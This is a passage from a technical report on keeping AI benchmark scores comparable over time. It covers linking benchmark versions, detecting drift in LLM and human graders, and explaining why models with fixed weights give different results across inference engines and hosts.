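### When the shift depends on ability

Costa tests whether a change of version moves all models equally by fitting a straight line to the scores of models that took both versions:

$$g(Y_{\text{new}}) = \alpha + \beta\, g(Y_{\text{old}}) + \varepsilon$$

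The function g puts the scores on a chosen scale, such as logits. If the slope β is 1, every model's score shifts by the same amount, α, on that scale, and a single reference is enough to estimate it. If β is not 1, the shift depends on the model's ability, and a single reference is not enough because it gives one equation with two unknowns, α and β.

Costa fitted the line to the logarithms of seven models' time horizons (the length of task that a model completes half the time) on METR's old and new task suites. The slope was 1.206, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.021 to 1.390. Leaving out any one model gave slopes between 1.126 and 1.275. With a slope of 1.206, if one model's horizon is twice another's on the old suite, it is about 2.3 times the other's on the new suite.

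This can mislead an evaluator who has only a weak reference. Suppose the reference's horizon falls from ten minutes on the old suite to seven on the new one. A frontier model with an old horizon of 160 minutes, 16 times the reference's, would have a new horizon of 198 minutes, about 28 times the reference's. Its horizon rises by 24% while the reference's falls by 30%. An evaluator who knew only the new figure and divided it by 0.7 to undo the reference's fall would estimate the old horizon at 283 minutes, which is further from the true 160 than the uncorrected 198.

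The evidence for a slope above 1 is suggestive but not strong, because the interval almost reaches 1. METR also changed its harness at the same time, so the slope may not be due to the tasks alone. Costa's method treats the old scores as exact, but random errors in them usually make a fitted line too flat, so the true slope could be steeper.

Whether the slope is 1 also depends on the scale. Costa compared six models' scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and MMLU-Pro, its harder successor:

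| Scale | Slope |
|---|---|
| Percentage | 1.312 |
| Logarithm of the percentage | 1.984 |
| Logit | 0.976 |
| Probit (like the logit, but based on the normal distribution) | 1.043 |

A ten-percentage-point lead on MMLU corresponded to a lead of about 13 points on MMLU-Pro, so subtracting a constant would not have worked. On the logit scale, the slope relating the two sets of scores was close to 1, as the Rasch correction requires, but with six models the slope's confidence interval runs from 0.793 to 1.159. MMLU-Pro also changed the questions, the answer options and the amount of reasoning required, so Costa regards the comparison as a stress test rather than a link between two versions of the same exam.

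Both comparisons had an 80% chance of detecting a slope only if it differed from 1 by about 25%. To detect a difference of 10%, Costa estimates that an evaluator would need about 23 shared models in the MMLU case and 31 in METR's. These estimates assume the same noise and the same spread of abilities as in the existing data. The spread matters because the standard error of a fitted slope is approximately

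$$\text{SE}(\beta) \approx \frac{s}{\text{SD}(x)\,\sqrt{n}}$$

where s is the scatter of the points around the line, SD(x) is the spread of the old scores and n is the number of models. Doubling the spread reduces the error as much as using four times as many models. Costa therefore recommends choosing shared models from across the range of old scores and from different model families.

An evaluator can tolerate some uncertainty about the slope if the reference is close to the target. If the true slope is 1.1 and the evaluator assumes 1, the error for a target two logits above the reference is about 0.2 logits, or roughly three percentage points at a score of 80%. For a target half a logit above the reference, the error is less than one point.

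### Linking through shared tasks

Evaluators can also link two versions through tasks that appear in both, as exam boards do with secret questions. *Growing Pains*, by Habba, Itzhak and colleagues, applies this method to a growing collection of benchmarks. It first uses many models' answers to estimate each question's difficulty and how well it separates strong models from weak ones. It then chooses up to 100 representative questions from each benchmark as anchors and keeps their estimates fixed. When a new benchmark is added, the method estimates these properties only for the new questions, so evaluators don't have to re-run models they have already tested.

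Habba and colleagues tested the method on data from about 400 models. With 100 anchors per benchmark, it predicted full scores to within two or three points on average and mostly preserved the models' ranking, with rank correlations of at least 0.9. But the method can need many reference models at the start. On one collection of benchmarks, the errors were unstable with 25 reference models and stabilized only at around 100, although 25 were enough on another collection.

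The experiment simulated growth by adding existing benchmarks in random order, so it did not test whether the anchors stay equally difficult over the years. If an anchor's answer leaks, or an update breaks the software it needs, the fixed difficulty value becomes wrong and biases every later estimate. Re-running a reference model on the anchors would help detect broken ones. To find leaks that a re-run does not reveal, the evaluator can check whether new models do unexpectedly well on some anchors compared with others.

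*Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* (Wang, Yu and Zhang, 2026) combines fixed models with shared questions. A panel of nine reference models answers each question 40 times, and their pass rates place the question on a scale of difficulty. The panel can later place new questions on the same scale, and other models then only need to answer the questions. This comes close to a reference panel, but its purpose is to measure new questions, not to detect changes in old ones. Wang and colleagues assume that the panel's abilities cover those of the models being tested. If all nine models fail a question every time, the results show that it is hard but not how hard.

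### Joint models of many benchmarks

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, link whole benchmarks instead of individual questions. They fitted one equation to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. With the letters changed to match the Rasch model above, it is

$$\ln\frac{Y}{1-Y} = s_b\,(\theta_m - \delta_b)$$

Here Y is model m's score on benchmark b, and the slope s describes how quickly scores on that benchmark rise with ability. The slope is steep if the benchmark's tasks are all about equally difficult and shallow if their difficulty varies widely. No model has to take every benchmark, and the 1,324 scores cover only about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. But the benchmarks must have enough models in common to be connected, so Ho and colleagues left out any model with results on three benchmarks or fewer.

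An evaluator could use this method for a revision by treating the old and new versions as separate benchmarks. Combining their two equations gives

$$\ln\frac{Y_{\text{new}}}{1-Y_{\text{new}}} = \frac{s_{\text{new}}}{s_{\text{old}}}\,\ln\frac{Y_{\text{old}}}{1-Y_{\text{old}}} + s_{\text{new}}(\delta_{\text{old}} - \delta_{\text{new}})$$

Costa's β is therefore the ratio of the two slopes. It differs from 1 when a revision changes the spread of task difficulties, even if the average difficulty stays the same. For example, a revision might replace medium-difficulty tasks with some very easy and some very hard ones.

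The method still describes each model with a single number, which fits some models badly. Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, which uses images, while Gemini models tended to do the opposite. Ho and colleagues also think they overestimated the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, because few models had yet scored well on them. The difficulty of a new version of a benchmark could be overestimated in the same way if most of the shared models are old and weak.

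### How many models the statistics need

The Rasch model and its extensions belong to item response theory, which psychologists developed for exams with thousands of candidates and perhaps 50 questions. AI benchmarks often have thousands of questions and few AI models, many of them closely related. In *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026) simulated results under 18,000 combinations of conditions, based on six real benchmarks, and compared four ways of fitting item response models. The classical methods could become impossible to compute on large benchmarks. The methods that could handle large benchmarks sometimes gave unreliable rankings and estimates of question difficulty when there were few AI models or when the AI models' abilities were not normally distributed.

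In *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) divided each benchmark into parts, estimated the questions' difficulties separately in each part, and used more than 3,000 models as shared test-takers to put the parts on one scale. Their linking method matches both the average and the spread of the two sets of estimates. A single reference model has no spread, so it can supply only the shift between scales. Their statistical model fitted the data acceptably on all five benchmarks, whereas an earlier method that estimated up to 15 abilities from 395 models fitted poorly on every one.

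An evaluator with a panel of five models cannot meet these requirements. The evaluator can still make the simple correction from 80% to 86%, because it estimates only one quantity, but five models provide little evidence about whether the correction's assumptions hold.

### Ranking within one session

LLMEval-Fair largely avoids the problem by comparing models with each other. If an evaluator runs all the models on the same questions at the same time, an unusually hard set lowers every model's score, and their ranking should change little. The ranking is enough to choose among today's models, but it does not show how fast AI is improving. The top model in 2026 could be much better than the top model in 2025, or no better at all.

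To measure progress, the evaluator has to include some of last year's models in this year's session. Zhang and colleagues make this comparison easier by drawing every test at random from the same question bank, so the tests should be about equally difficult on average. A frozen open-weight model would be available for every session, but as new models move further ahead of it, the gap between them depends more and more on how difficulty is distributed across the questions.

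## Can a fixed reference reveal a change in the grader?

Re-running a reference model produces new outputs, so a change in its score could come from any part of the evaluation. Re-grading its stored outputs tests only the grader. If the scores change, either the grader has changed or it scores inconsistently.

Doing both separates the grader's effect from the rest. Suppose a reference model scored 60% in March and scores 54% when the evaluator re-runs it in September:

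| Outputs | March grader | September grader |
|---|---|---|
| Written in March | 60% | 56% |
| Written in September | – | 54% |

The grader accounts for four of the six points, because the same answers scored 60% and 56%. The other two points come from something earlier in the evaluation or from chance variation in the model's answers. NAEP's trend scoring makes the same comparison using answers from earlier school tests.

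This only works if the evaluator has saved everything the grader needs, including the task, the marking guide and, for an agent, the final state of its files. The grader's own replies are worth saving too. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026), pairs of grading models debated which of two answers was better. Accuracy rose by up to 32 percentage points when a weak grader debated a strong one. But the software counted any unreadable first verdict as a vote for answer A and did not save the raw replies, so nobody could tell how much of the gain came from the debate.

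### Silent changes and ordinary noise

Re-grading the same answers can reveal a change in the grader. In *QuantiBias*, which measured how often compressed models endorse stereotypes, the Gemini grader's labels changed within a day. On the second grading, 24 of the 75 answers that Gemini had labelled as endorsements lost that label, and none of the other 75 gained it. If the grader had been randomly inconsistent, some answers should have gained the label too. The likely cause was the program that the researcher used to reach Gemini, which had updated automatically and begun adding about 520 tokens before the prompt. An evaluator who wants to freeze a grader therefore has to freeze its prompt and software as well as the model.

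The drift was large enough to reverse a comparison. On the first grading, an uncompressed Qwen model endorsed the stereotype in 12.5% of answers, and a lightly compressed version graded in a later batch did so in 11.2%, so compression seemed to improve the model slightly. When Gemini graded both models' answers on the same day, the uncompressed model's rate was only 8.5%, and compression seemed to make the model slightly worse, though the uncertainty ranges overlap and there may be no real difference. On re-grading, the rate for another set of answers fell by 3.6 points and the rate for a third rose by 1.5, so no single correction would have fixed all three.

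Unchanged graders also give different verdicts on identical inputs. In *Pinned and Still Unstable*, Ayyagari (2026) ran four grading models ten times each on the same stored answers, with the model version fixed and the randomness setting at zero. On Arena-Hard, two runs of Claude Haiku 4.5 disagreed on 0.13% of verdicts, two runs of Gemini 2.5 Pro on 4.9%, and two runs of Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 5.2%. Gemini's disagreements mostly cancelled out, and its top one, top three and top five contained the same models in every run. For the study's two Sonnet graders, the top three or top five changed in about half of the comparisons between runs.

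As with NAEP's raters, a change in the average score is a better sign of drift than the number of changed verdicts. An evaluator can measure how much a grader normally varies by grading the stored outputs twice before any update. This is unnecessary for most grading programs, which give the same verdict every time.

### Replacing one grader with another

Evaluators also replace graders on purpose, usually because they expect a newer model to grade better. Yang and colleagues tested this using four sizes of the open-weight model Qwen3 and four successive releases of MiniMax as graders, on four sets of answers that people had already judged. Moving from the smallest Qwen3 to the next size raised agreement with people from 46% to 62% on LLMBar, a set of deliberately tricky comparisons. No other step gave a reliable gain, and successive MiniMax releases differed by at most 2.2 points.

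Two graders can correlate about equally well with human marks and still give very different scores. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had 12 models mark 977 Brazilian school essays on a scale from 0 to 1,000. Each model's marks had a correlation of 0.47 to 0.56 with the human marks, but the harshest model's average was 219 points below the most lenient one's. A constant difference in scores doesn't affect correlation, so an evaluator who checked only that a new grader correlated with human marks as well as the old one would miss such a gap.

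All five changes of version in the study shifted the average mark for the same essays:

| Old and new grader | Change in average mark |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 → 4.5 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 → 4.6 | −133 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 → 4.6 | −19 |
| Nova Lite → Nova 2 Lite | +125 |
| Llama 3.3 → Llama 4 | −71 |

If a school had switched its grader from Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 between two years, its pupils' marks would have fallen by 133 points even if the pupils wrote equally well. Re-grading a fixed set of 20 essays and comparing each essay's two marks had at least an 86% chance of detecting four of the five grader changes. Detecting the fifth, a shift of 19 points, took about 100 essays.

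A grader can change in ways that its average mark does not show. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* had old and new versions of three open-weight models grade the same research proposals. The newer Qwen was more lenient by about a third of a standard deviation, and an evaluator could correct that average with a constant. The newer Mistral gave 93% of the proposals the same score. It still wrote specific comments on each proposal and could list the proposal's defects, but its scores had become almost useless because no correction can recover a ranking from identical scores.

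The study therefore proposes checking a new grader on a small fixed set, with about 200 gradings, before using it. The evaluator first checks whether the scores still distinguish good work from bad, and rejects the grader if they do not. The evaluator then compares the new ranking with the old one. If the rankings differ by more than those from two gradings by the same model, the evaluator has to re-grade all the old outputs or keep the old grader. Adjusting the scores is enough only if just the average has changed.

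### When people are the graders

Human graders drift too, and the best evidence comes from votes on Chatbot Arena. Visitors write a request, see answers from two anonymous models, and can vote for one of the answers, a tie, or "both are bad". *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* analysed 1,260,967 of these votes from May 2023 to August 2024. The votes covered 2,231 pairs of models. None of these models changed, because each was either a dated version from its developer or a model with fixed open weights.

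The study compared each pair only with itself over time. The share of "both are bad" votes was 17.1% overall and rose by an average of 1.71 percentage points a month. It rose in all fourteen pairs that had at least 50 votes in both mid-2023 and 2024, from 15.5% to 23.3% overall.

Voters' choices between the two answers were much steadier. In 2024, the stronger model's share of votes that picked a winner had a trend of 0.00 points a month. The 95% interval for its total change over those seven months is −1.9 to +1.9 points, while "both are bad" votes rose by about 14 points. The stronger model's share fell during 2023, but far fewer people voted then, and they compared a small set of early models.

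These votes resemble a re-run more than a re-grading, since the models were writing new answers to new requests. Harder requests, changes in how companies ran the models, or a different crowd of voters could all have produced the same trend. The study tested each explanation by restricting or adjusting the comparison:

| Votes compared | Monthly rise in "both are bad" |
|---|---|
| All votes on unchanged pairs | 1.71 points |
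| Adjusted for the request's language, content and difficulty | 1.63 |
| Easy English requests with a single reply | 1.30 |
| Models whose answers stayed about the same length | 1.16 |
| The same voter over time | 1.90 |
| The same voter on the same pair, over a month apart | 2.30 |
| First votes only, by the voter's month of arrival | 1.25 |

Adjusting for the difficulty of requests did not remove most of the trend, so harder requests are not the main cause. Individual voters became harsher over time, so the replacement of lenient voters by harsh ones cannot be the whole explanation. Newcomers were also harsher from their first vote than earlier newcomers had been. Changes to the website do not explain the trend either, because it continued in the periods between them.

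These tests leave some room for doubt. The data identify a voter by network address, which several people may share. They don't include the text of requests or answers, so the adjustment for difficulty relies on labels that a language model assigned. Restricting the comparison to frequently repeated requests gave a similar estimate, 1.61 points a month, but too few people had voted on those requests to rule out zero. The votes also don't show whether people wanted better answers or had become better at noticing flaws.

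The study then tried to remove the drift. For each of 18 frequently judged models, it estimated how much "both are bad" votes had risen each month on pairs that did not include that model, then subtracted this rise from the model's own results. If a model's share of these votes went from 12% to 20% while the share on the other pairs rose by seven points, the corrected rise would be one point. The correction reduced the average trend from 1.40 points a month to 0.19. Before it, 17 of the 18 unchanged models seemed to be getting significantly worse. Afterward, three did, and one seemed to be improving.

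Frozen models can thus correct for drifting graders, at least when the drift affects most models similarly. The correction also matters for measuring progress. A typical model on the site in August 2024 would be expected to score 78% against a typical one from May 2023. Yet "both are bad" votes made up 19.4% of all votes in the first month and 20.6% in the last, so anyone tracking only that figure would conclude that AI had not improved.

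The data end in August 2024, so they cannot show whether voters have kept getting stricter since then. The study suggests that showing voters the same saved requests and answers would be a better control, because both the task and the models would stay fixed. It also advises publishing both corrected and uncorrected results. People's needs may have grown, and a measure of current satisfaction should reflect that.

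### Did the product change, or the grader?

Companies often monitor a chatbot by having a grading model score its answers. When the average score falls, staff have to decide whether the chatbot has become worse or the grader stricter. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) proposes keeping 200 old answers that people have already scored. After every fifth new answer, the current grader re-scores one of the 200, chosen at random. Updates to the chatbot can't affect these old answers, so if the gap between the grader's scores and the human ones changes, the grader must have changed.

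Single scores are noisy, so the method accumulates evidence with a betting test:

1. Before monitoring starts, the original grader scores all 200 answers. The average gap between its scores and the human ones becomes the baseline. Li puts the gap on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0.5 means exact agreement.
2. An imaginary gambler starts with $1 and bets that the next gap will fall below the baseline, meaning that the grader has become stricter. The size of the bet can depend only on earlier results.
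3. After each re-scoring, the gambler's money is multiplied by 1 + λ(baseline − gap), where λ is the size of the bet. With a baseline of 0.50, a gap of 0.40 and λ at 0.5, the money grows by 5%.
4. If the grader has not changed, gains and losses balance on average, and the game is fair. The chance that a fair game starting with $1 ever reaches $100 is at most 1%.

In the main experiment, the grader scored five qualities, such as correctness and helpfulness. For each quality, Li ran two games, one betting that the grader had become stricter and one that it had become more lenient. An alarm would go off if any of the ten games reached $100. The total risk of a false alarm is therefore at most 10%, however long the monitoring lasts. Keeping the risk this low delays the alarm somewhat. If every re-scoring increased a game's money by 5%, the alarm would come after 95 re-scorings, or 475 new answers.

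A common alternative is to run a z-test, an ordinary significance test, on the most recent gaps each time a new one arrives. Each test has about a 5% chance of a false alarm, so the overall chance grows as the tests are repeated. The repeated z-tests raised a false alarm on 75% of streams where nothing had changed, compared with 3% for the betting test.

A second betting test monitors the chatbot's scores. If only this test raises an alarm, Li's rule attributes the change to the chatbot. The rule attributes the change to the grader if the test on the old answers raises an alarm first, or does so within a set number of new answers after the second test's alarm. The waiting period is necessary because a stricter grader also lowers the chatbot's scores, which may set off the second test first.

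Li tried the method on simulated streams of 1,200 chatbot answers, with the grader changing after the first 300. When a newer Gemini version replaced the original grader, the rule correctly attributed the change to the grader in all 60 runs. But the new version was more lenient, and the test on the chatbot only detects falling scores, so the rule was unlikely to attribute the change to the chatbot. Giving the original grader a stricter prompt was a harder test. With a waiting period of 300 answers, the rule correctly attributed the change to the grader in 110 of 120 runs and wrongly attributed it to the chatbot in the other ten. With a waiting period of 50, it made that error in 29 runs. On a second dataset, of text summaries, the rule detected the new version in 50 of 60 runs and correctly attributed the stricter prompt's effect to the grader in all 120 runs with the longer wait.

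In half of the runs with the stricter prompt, the chatbot had also become worse. The rule still reports only the change in the grader, because a changed grader makes the chatbot's scores unreliable. Staff would have to correct the grader and then check the chatbot again.

The fixed set also has to be large enough and re-scored often enough. With 50 old answers and one re-scoring for every 20 new answers, the rule wrongly attributed the change to the chatbot in 48 of 60 runs in which only the grader had changed. Even with the larger set, subtle changes take time to detect. The new Gemini version went undetected for a median of 498 answers. The test also combines all topics, so it could miss a grader change limited to one topic, such as programming.

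An evaluator can detect drift without human scores. Human scores stay fixed, so any change in the average gap between them and the grader's scores equals the change in the grader's own average. An evaluator with stored outputs from a reference model could instead subtract the old grader's scores from the new grader's, as Sunkavalli's comparison of 20 essays does. Human scores are needed to decide whether the new grader is more or less accurate than the old one.

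### Drift that old outputs miss

Re-grading old outputs, like trend scoring in schools, misses errors that affect only a new kind of answer. Suppose an update makes the grader ignore everything after the first 20 pages. A reference model's stored two-page answers would get the same marks as before, but the grader would ignore half of each 40-page report from a new model.

*LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* provides strong evidence that changing the grader can lower scores for weak work and raise them for strong work. When a newer Gemma model replaced the older one as the grader, scores fell by 0.80 standard deviations for the third of proposals that human reviewers had rated lowest, but rose by 0.20 for the middle third and 0.43 for the top third. An evaluator whose stored outputs all resembled the lowest third would have adjusted a strong new model's scores upward when they needed to come down.

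A fixed set can also show the direction of a grader change correctly but get its size wrong. When GPT-5.5 replaced GPT-5.4 as the grader, scores fell by 0.45 standard deviations on the 48 proposals chosen for the check and by 0.73 on a wider set. Sunkavalli also found that graders' harshness depended on quality in three of four sets of English essays. Graders were harsher on better essays in two sets and on worse essays in the third. The control samples in the Nanjing hospital failed for a similar reason.

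Evaluators can keep adding outputs from new models to the stored set and, if the old grader is still available, have both graders mark them. Suppose the new grader scores a reference model's old outputs two points higher than the old grader did, but scores a target model's outputs six points higher. The evaluator then knows, without any human marks, that the change of grader raised the target's score by six points.

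If the old grader is gone, the evaluator needs people to mark a sample of the new outputs. Suppose the current grader scores the old outputs three points higher than people do, and the new ones ten points higher. The target's lead over the reference is then about seven points too large. The evaluator can correct the lead but can't conclude that the grader has drifted, because the old grader might have overrated the new outputs just as much.

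People's standards may also have changed since they marked the old outputs, as happened on Chatbot Arena. Evaluators can check for this by mixing some old outputs into each marking session without saying which ones are old.

A few human marks help correct a grader's average score but do less to correct its scores on individual answers. In Sunkavalli's tests, an uncorrected grader had a typical error of 191 points out of 1,000. Correcting its average with ten human-marked essays reduced the error to 167, and using 100 essays reduced it only to 160. Most of the remaining error came from disagreement about particular essays. Even ten human marks per model could be expensive for long agent transcripts, which may take an expert hours to read.

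### An open-weight model as the grader

Evaluators can keep an old grader available by choosing one with open weights. A closed grader can become unavailable before a study is finished. Sunkavalli lost access to Claude Sonnet 4 after it had marked the study's Portuguese essays but before it could mark the English ones. The existing marks were still usable, but the model could not be used to mark anything new. With a downloaded grader, an evaluator could apply the same model to outputs from 2024, 2026 and 2028.

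The grader also has to be good enough. Yang and colleagues found that Qwen3-32B, the largest open-weight Qwen model they tested, agreed with people on 68% of LLMBar comparisons, while the best grader in the study reached 90%. Irrelevant details also changed small graders' verdicts more often. Swapping the order of the two answers changed 32% of the smallest Qwen model's verdicts, compared with 12–15% for the MiniMax models.

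A fixed grader becomes less suitable as the models it marks improve. *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (2025) examined grading models trained on answers from the AI models of the time. Most had difficulty judging answers from later, stronger models but little difficulty with answers from older ones. Further training on newer answers made their performance more balanced across older and newer answers, but it also produces a new grader, so the evaluator has to link its scores to the old grader's.

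Even a grader that never changes can make errors that grow over time. Suppose it adds five points to every long answer. If 20% of last year's answers were long, this bias added one point to the average. If 80% of this year's are long, it adds four, so three points of the apparent improvement come from the bias. Re-grading last year's outputs would not reveal the problem, because the grader would give them the same marks.

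An evaluator could therefore use two graders, the best current model for the published score and a fixed open-weight model as a check. If the target scores 12 points above the reference with both graders, a recent change in the main grader probably doesn't explain the lead. If the lead is 12 points with the main grader but only four with the fixed one, the main grader may have drifted, or the fixed grader may be unable to detect what is better about the new answers. People would then need to mark some of the outputs on which the graders disagree. None of these studies tested this combination.

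## Does a model with fixed weights behave the same every time?

The same weights can produce different text from one run to the next, and different average scores on different companies' servers. An evaluator can keep the weight file unchanged for decades, but the reference model's results can still vary with the inference stack that runs it.

Some of the variation is deliberate. At each step the model gives every possible next token a score, called a logit, and the software converts the logits into probabilities. It usually picks a token at random according to those probabilities, so two runs can differ. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At a temperature of zero, the software always takes the token with the highest logit, which is called greedy decoding. Even then, the same prompt often produces different text.

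### How a rounding error becomes a different answer

Computers round after each addition, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. Zhang (2025), in *Notes & Learnings*, gives the example of adding 1,230 + 23.4 + 23.4 in a 16-bit format. Between 1,024 and 2,048, this format can store only whole numbers. Adding from left to right gives 1,253.4, which rounds to 1,253, and then 1,276.4, which rounds to 1,276. Adding the two small numbers first gives 46.8, and then 1,276.8, which rounds to 1,277.

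A model calculates each logit from a great many such sums, and their order can depend on what else the server is doing:

1. To save time, the server processes several users' requests together in a batch.
2. The inference engine, the program that runs the model, has several routines for the same calculation and chooses one according to the size of the batch. Some routines split a long sum into parts and add up the parts at the end.
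3. A different split leads to different rounding, so the logits change slightly.
4. If two tokens were almost tied, the change can reverse their order.
5. The model reads its own text when choosing the next token, so the rest of the answer can take a different course.

In a September 2025 post summarised in Zhang's notes, Horace He and others at the AI company Thinking Machines identify changing server load as the main reason hosted models' outputs vary at a temperature of zero.

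Qi, Reviriego and colleagues (2026) recorded one such reversal in *BlockLock*, when they repeatedly gave Qwen3-8B the same question with greedy decoding. At the 280th step, one logit came out as 24.5 instead of 24.625, which swapped the top two tokens and changed everything after them. In bfloat16, a 16-bit format that many models use, neighbouring numbers of this size are 0.125 apart, so the smallest possible change was enough to cause the swap. The server was handling only one request at a time, so batching was not the cause. The variation came from one routine in Nvidia's software, and switching it off made the runs identical.

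Most of these changes don't affect whether a short answer is correct. In *Detent*, Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) ran Qwen3-30B on 1,319 school mathematics problems under three levels of server load. The text changed on 790 problems (60%) and the final answer on 33, but accuracy stayed between 93.7% and 94.0%.

Models that reason at length are less stable, because a longer text gives nearly tied tokens more chances to swap order, and these models often have such near-ties. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested a small reasoning model with greedy decoding on 12 combinations of processor (GPU) type, number of GPUs and batch size. On the AIME 2024 mathematics problems, the standard deviation of its accuracy was about 9 points in bfloat16 and zero in a 32-bit format. AIME has only 30 problems, so each is worth 3.3 points. On a set of 500 problems, the standard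 deviation was about 1 point.

Averaging many randomly sampled runs reduces the variation between set-ups. When Yuan and colleagues sampled the model's tokens at random, its average AIME score had a standard deviation across six set-ups of 1.7 points with 16 runs per set-up and 0.4 points with 64. A single greedy run looks more precise than it is because it doesn't show how much the result might differ on another machine.

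A small change can matter more for agents, because every later step could then differ. Qi and colleagues found that changing the batch shape altered the model's function call (its request to use a tool) on two of 188 queries. If every call in an agent's run carried the same risk, a run of 50 calls would have about a 41% chance of at least one change.

Some engines have a deterministic mode, which adds numbers in the same order whatever the load. Xin and colleagues found that these modes took 1.67 to 10.3 times as long per token as the standard settings, and built a method that took only 1.04 to 1.17 times as long. The method's outputs match only within one deployment. *DiFR* (2025) likewise limits exact comparison to cases where the model, software and device stay fixed.

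A deterministic mode suits tests with short questions and answers, because even one changed answer shows that something in the set-up has changed. It is less useful for agents, because dates, command timings and web pages differ between runs and become part of the model's input. Repeated runs are still needed, because a harmless edit to a prompt can change many answers at once, and one deterministic run can't show whether the model's average score has changed.

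### Larger differences between inference engines

Rounding usually moves scores less than the engine's default settings do. *The Silent Hyperparameter* (Pape, Evertz and Schönherr, 2026) traced much of the 16.6-point spread across engines to two defaults in Ollama, a popular program for running models locally. Ollama added an extra token at the start of the prompt and applied a word-repetition penalty that hurts step-by-step reasoning. Removing the token raised the affected reasoning model's score by 7.4 points, and removing the penalty raised it by 11.7.

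The effect depended heavily on the model. These are scores on the same school mathematics problems:

| Model | Standard reference software | Ollama |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 7B | 78.47% | 61.87% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 84.23% | 74.30% |
| Qwen3 4B | 90.83% | 90.75% |

An evaluator who moved to Ollama and checked the change with Qwen3 4B would have noticed nothing. Qwen3 4B's prompt format doesn't use a start token, so one of the two faults could not affect the model.

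Smaller differences remained after Pape and colleagues corrected the defaults. Many engines save time by reusing earlier computation when a prompt begins with text they have already processed. Turning this off raised one model's score on GPQA-Diamond by 3.5 points (seven questions) in Ollama and lowered it by 0.5 points in another engine. No such optimisation consistently raised or lowered scores, so an evaluator can't correct the scores by adding or subtracting a constant. Verma found that, even within a single engine, changing the routine for attention (the step in which a model relates each token to earlier ones) altered the generated text on 39–55% of prompts.

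Several other parts of the inference stack can change while the weight file stays the same. The chat template adds the markers that identify each speaker. The tool-call parser turns the model's text into a command that the harness can execute, and if the parser fails, even a correct call does nothing. Some hosts also quantize a model, rounding its weights to fewer bits to save memory. A quantized model keeps its name even though its weights differ slightly from those the developer released.

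### The same model on different hosts

Evaluators who rent open-weight models leave most of these settings to the host. Epoch AI measured the effect by running five open-weight models, including gpt-oss-120b, GLM-4.6 and Qwen3 235B, on GPQA-Diamond and changing only the host. It ran the test four times on each host and averaged the results. It retried each failed request up to three times and marked the question wrong if the request still failed.

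Scores differed between hosts for every model. Besides the truncated replies and the lost reasoning-effort setting described earlier, Epoch found hosts that rejected requests when too many arrived at once, and hosts whose maximum answer length was shorter than advertised. Some replies took longer than the ten-minute limit, and occasionally a model repeated the same passage until it ran out of tokens. Epoch left out hosts whose stated token limits were too low for the test, since gpt-oss-120b needs more than 32,000.

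Counting failed requests as wrong answers mixes the host's reliability with the model's accuracy. If a model would get 80% of questions right but a tenth of its requests fail, it scores 72%. Epoch normally makes sure that no failed requests remain in its published benchmark results, so it would report 80%. An evaluator who rents a reference model should record the error rate separately, or failures during a busy week at the host could make the benchmark look harder than it is.

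Hosts also served the newer GLM-4.6 noticeably worse than the established Qwen3. Epoch says that bugs are common when a model comes out and that hosts fix them over time. An evaluator who chose a hosted reference model in the first weeks after its release could therefore set the baseline too low, then mistake the host's bug fixes for the benchmark getting easier.

Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests models and hosts, compares each host with a copy of the official weights that it runs itself. It tests tool calling with 500 questions, scientific reasoning with 250 and recall from long documents with 25, and repeats each test three to ten times. A host's accuracy is the average of its three scores, each as a percentage of the reference copy's. The company's *gpt-oss-120b (High) API Provider Benchmarking & Analysis* covers 15 hosts, including these six:

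| Host | Accuracy relative to the reference copy | Failed requests in speed tests |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon Bedrock | 104% | 3.4% |
| CoreWeave | 100% | 11.9% |
| DeepInfra | 98% | 31.6% |
| Groq | 90% | 4.7% |
| Together AI | 81% | 7.3% |
| Google Vertex | 78% | 0.0% |

DeepInfra failed almost a third of requests but was nearly as accurate as the reference, while Google Vertex failed none and was the least accurate. On tool calling alone, some hosts scored 22%, compared with 37% for the reference. Such hosts would be a poor choice for running a reference model in agent tests. The lowest-scoring hosts of gpt-oss-120b and GLM-5.2 produced about half as many tokens as the reference copies, so a drop in answer length is a useful warning sign.

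A host's results can also change over time. *Open weight LLMs exhibit inconsistent performance across providers* (Willison, 2025) describes a comparison in which Artificial Analysis ran gpt-oss-120b 32 times per host on AIME 2025. Six hosts had a median score of 93.3%, while Microsoft's Azure had 80%. A Microsoft employee explained that Azure had been using an old version of vLLM, which ignored requests for high reasoning effort and used medium. Microsoft fixed this within days, and Azure's score rose to 93.3%. An evaluator who ran the model on Azure before and after the fix would have seen a 13-point rise with no change to the tasks, grader or harness.

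In that 2025 test, Together AI was among the best hosts and Amazon among the worst, the reverse of their later positions. The hosts may have changed, but the reversal could also be due to the tool calls and long documents added since the 2025 test, which covered only mathematics.

### What an evaluator has to store

To avoid these problems, an evaluator can run the reference model on its own machines and keep everything that affects the output:

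| What to store | Why |
|---|---|
| The weight files and a hash of each | A website can replace or withdraw its copy |
| The tokenizer and chat template | One extra token at the start of a prompt can cost several points |
| A container with the engine and its libraries, and the exact launch command | Defaults differ between engines and versions |
| The type and number of GPUs, and their driver version | They affect rounding, and the driver sits outside the container |
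| The temperature, reasoning effort, token limits and number of simultaneous requests | They affect how long the model reasons and how the server batches its work |
| The tool-call parser and its settings | A misread call counts as the model's failure |
| Some outputs with the probability of each token | They allow a check on a rebuilt copy |

A hash is a short code calculated from a file's contents, and changing even one bit of the file changes the code. A container packages a program with the other software it needs. Most of the table is based on the reporting advice of Pape and colleagues, which few researchers follow yet. Among 2,257 papers that used local models and released no code, only 36% named the engine. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues, 2026) advises researchers to note where and when they downloaded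 a model and, if they can, to store a copy.

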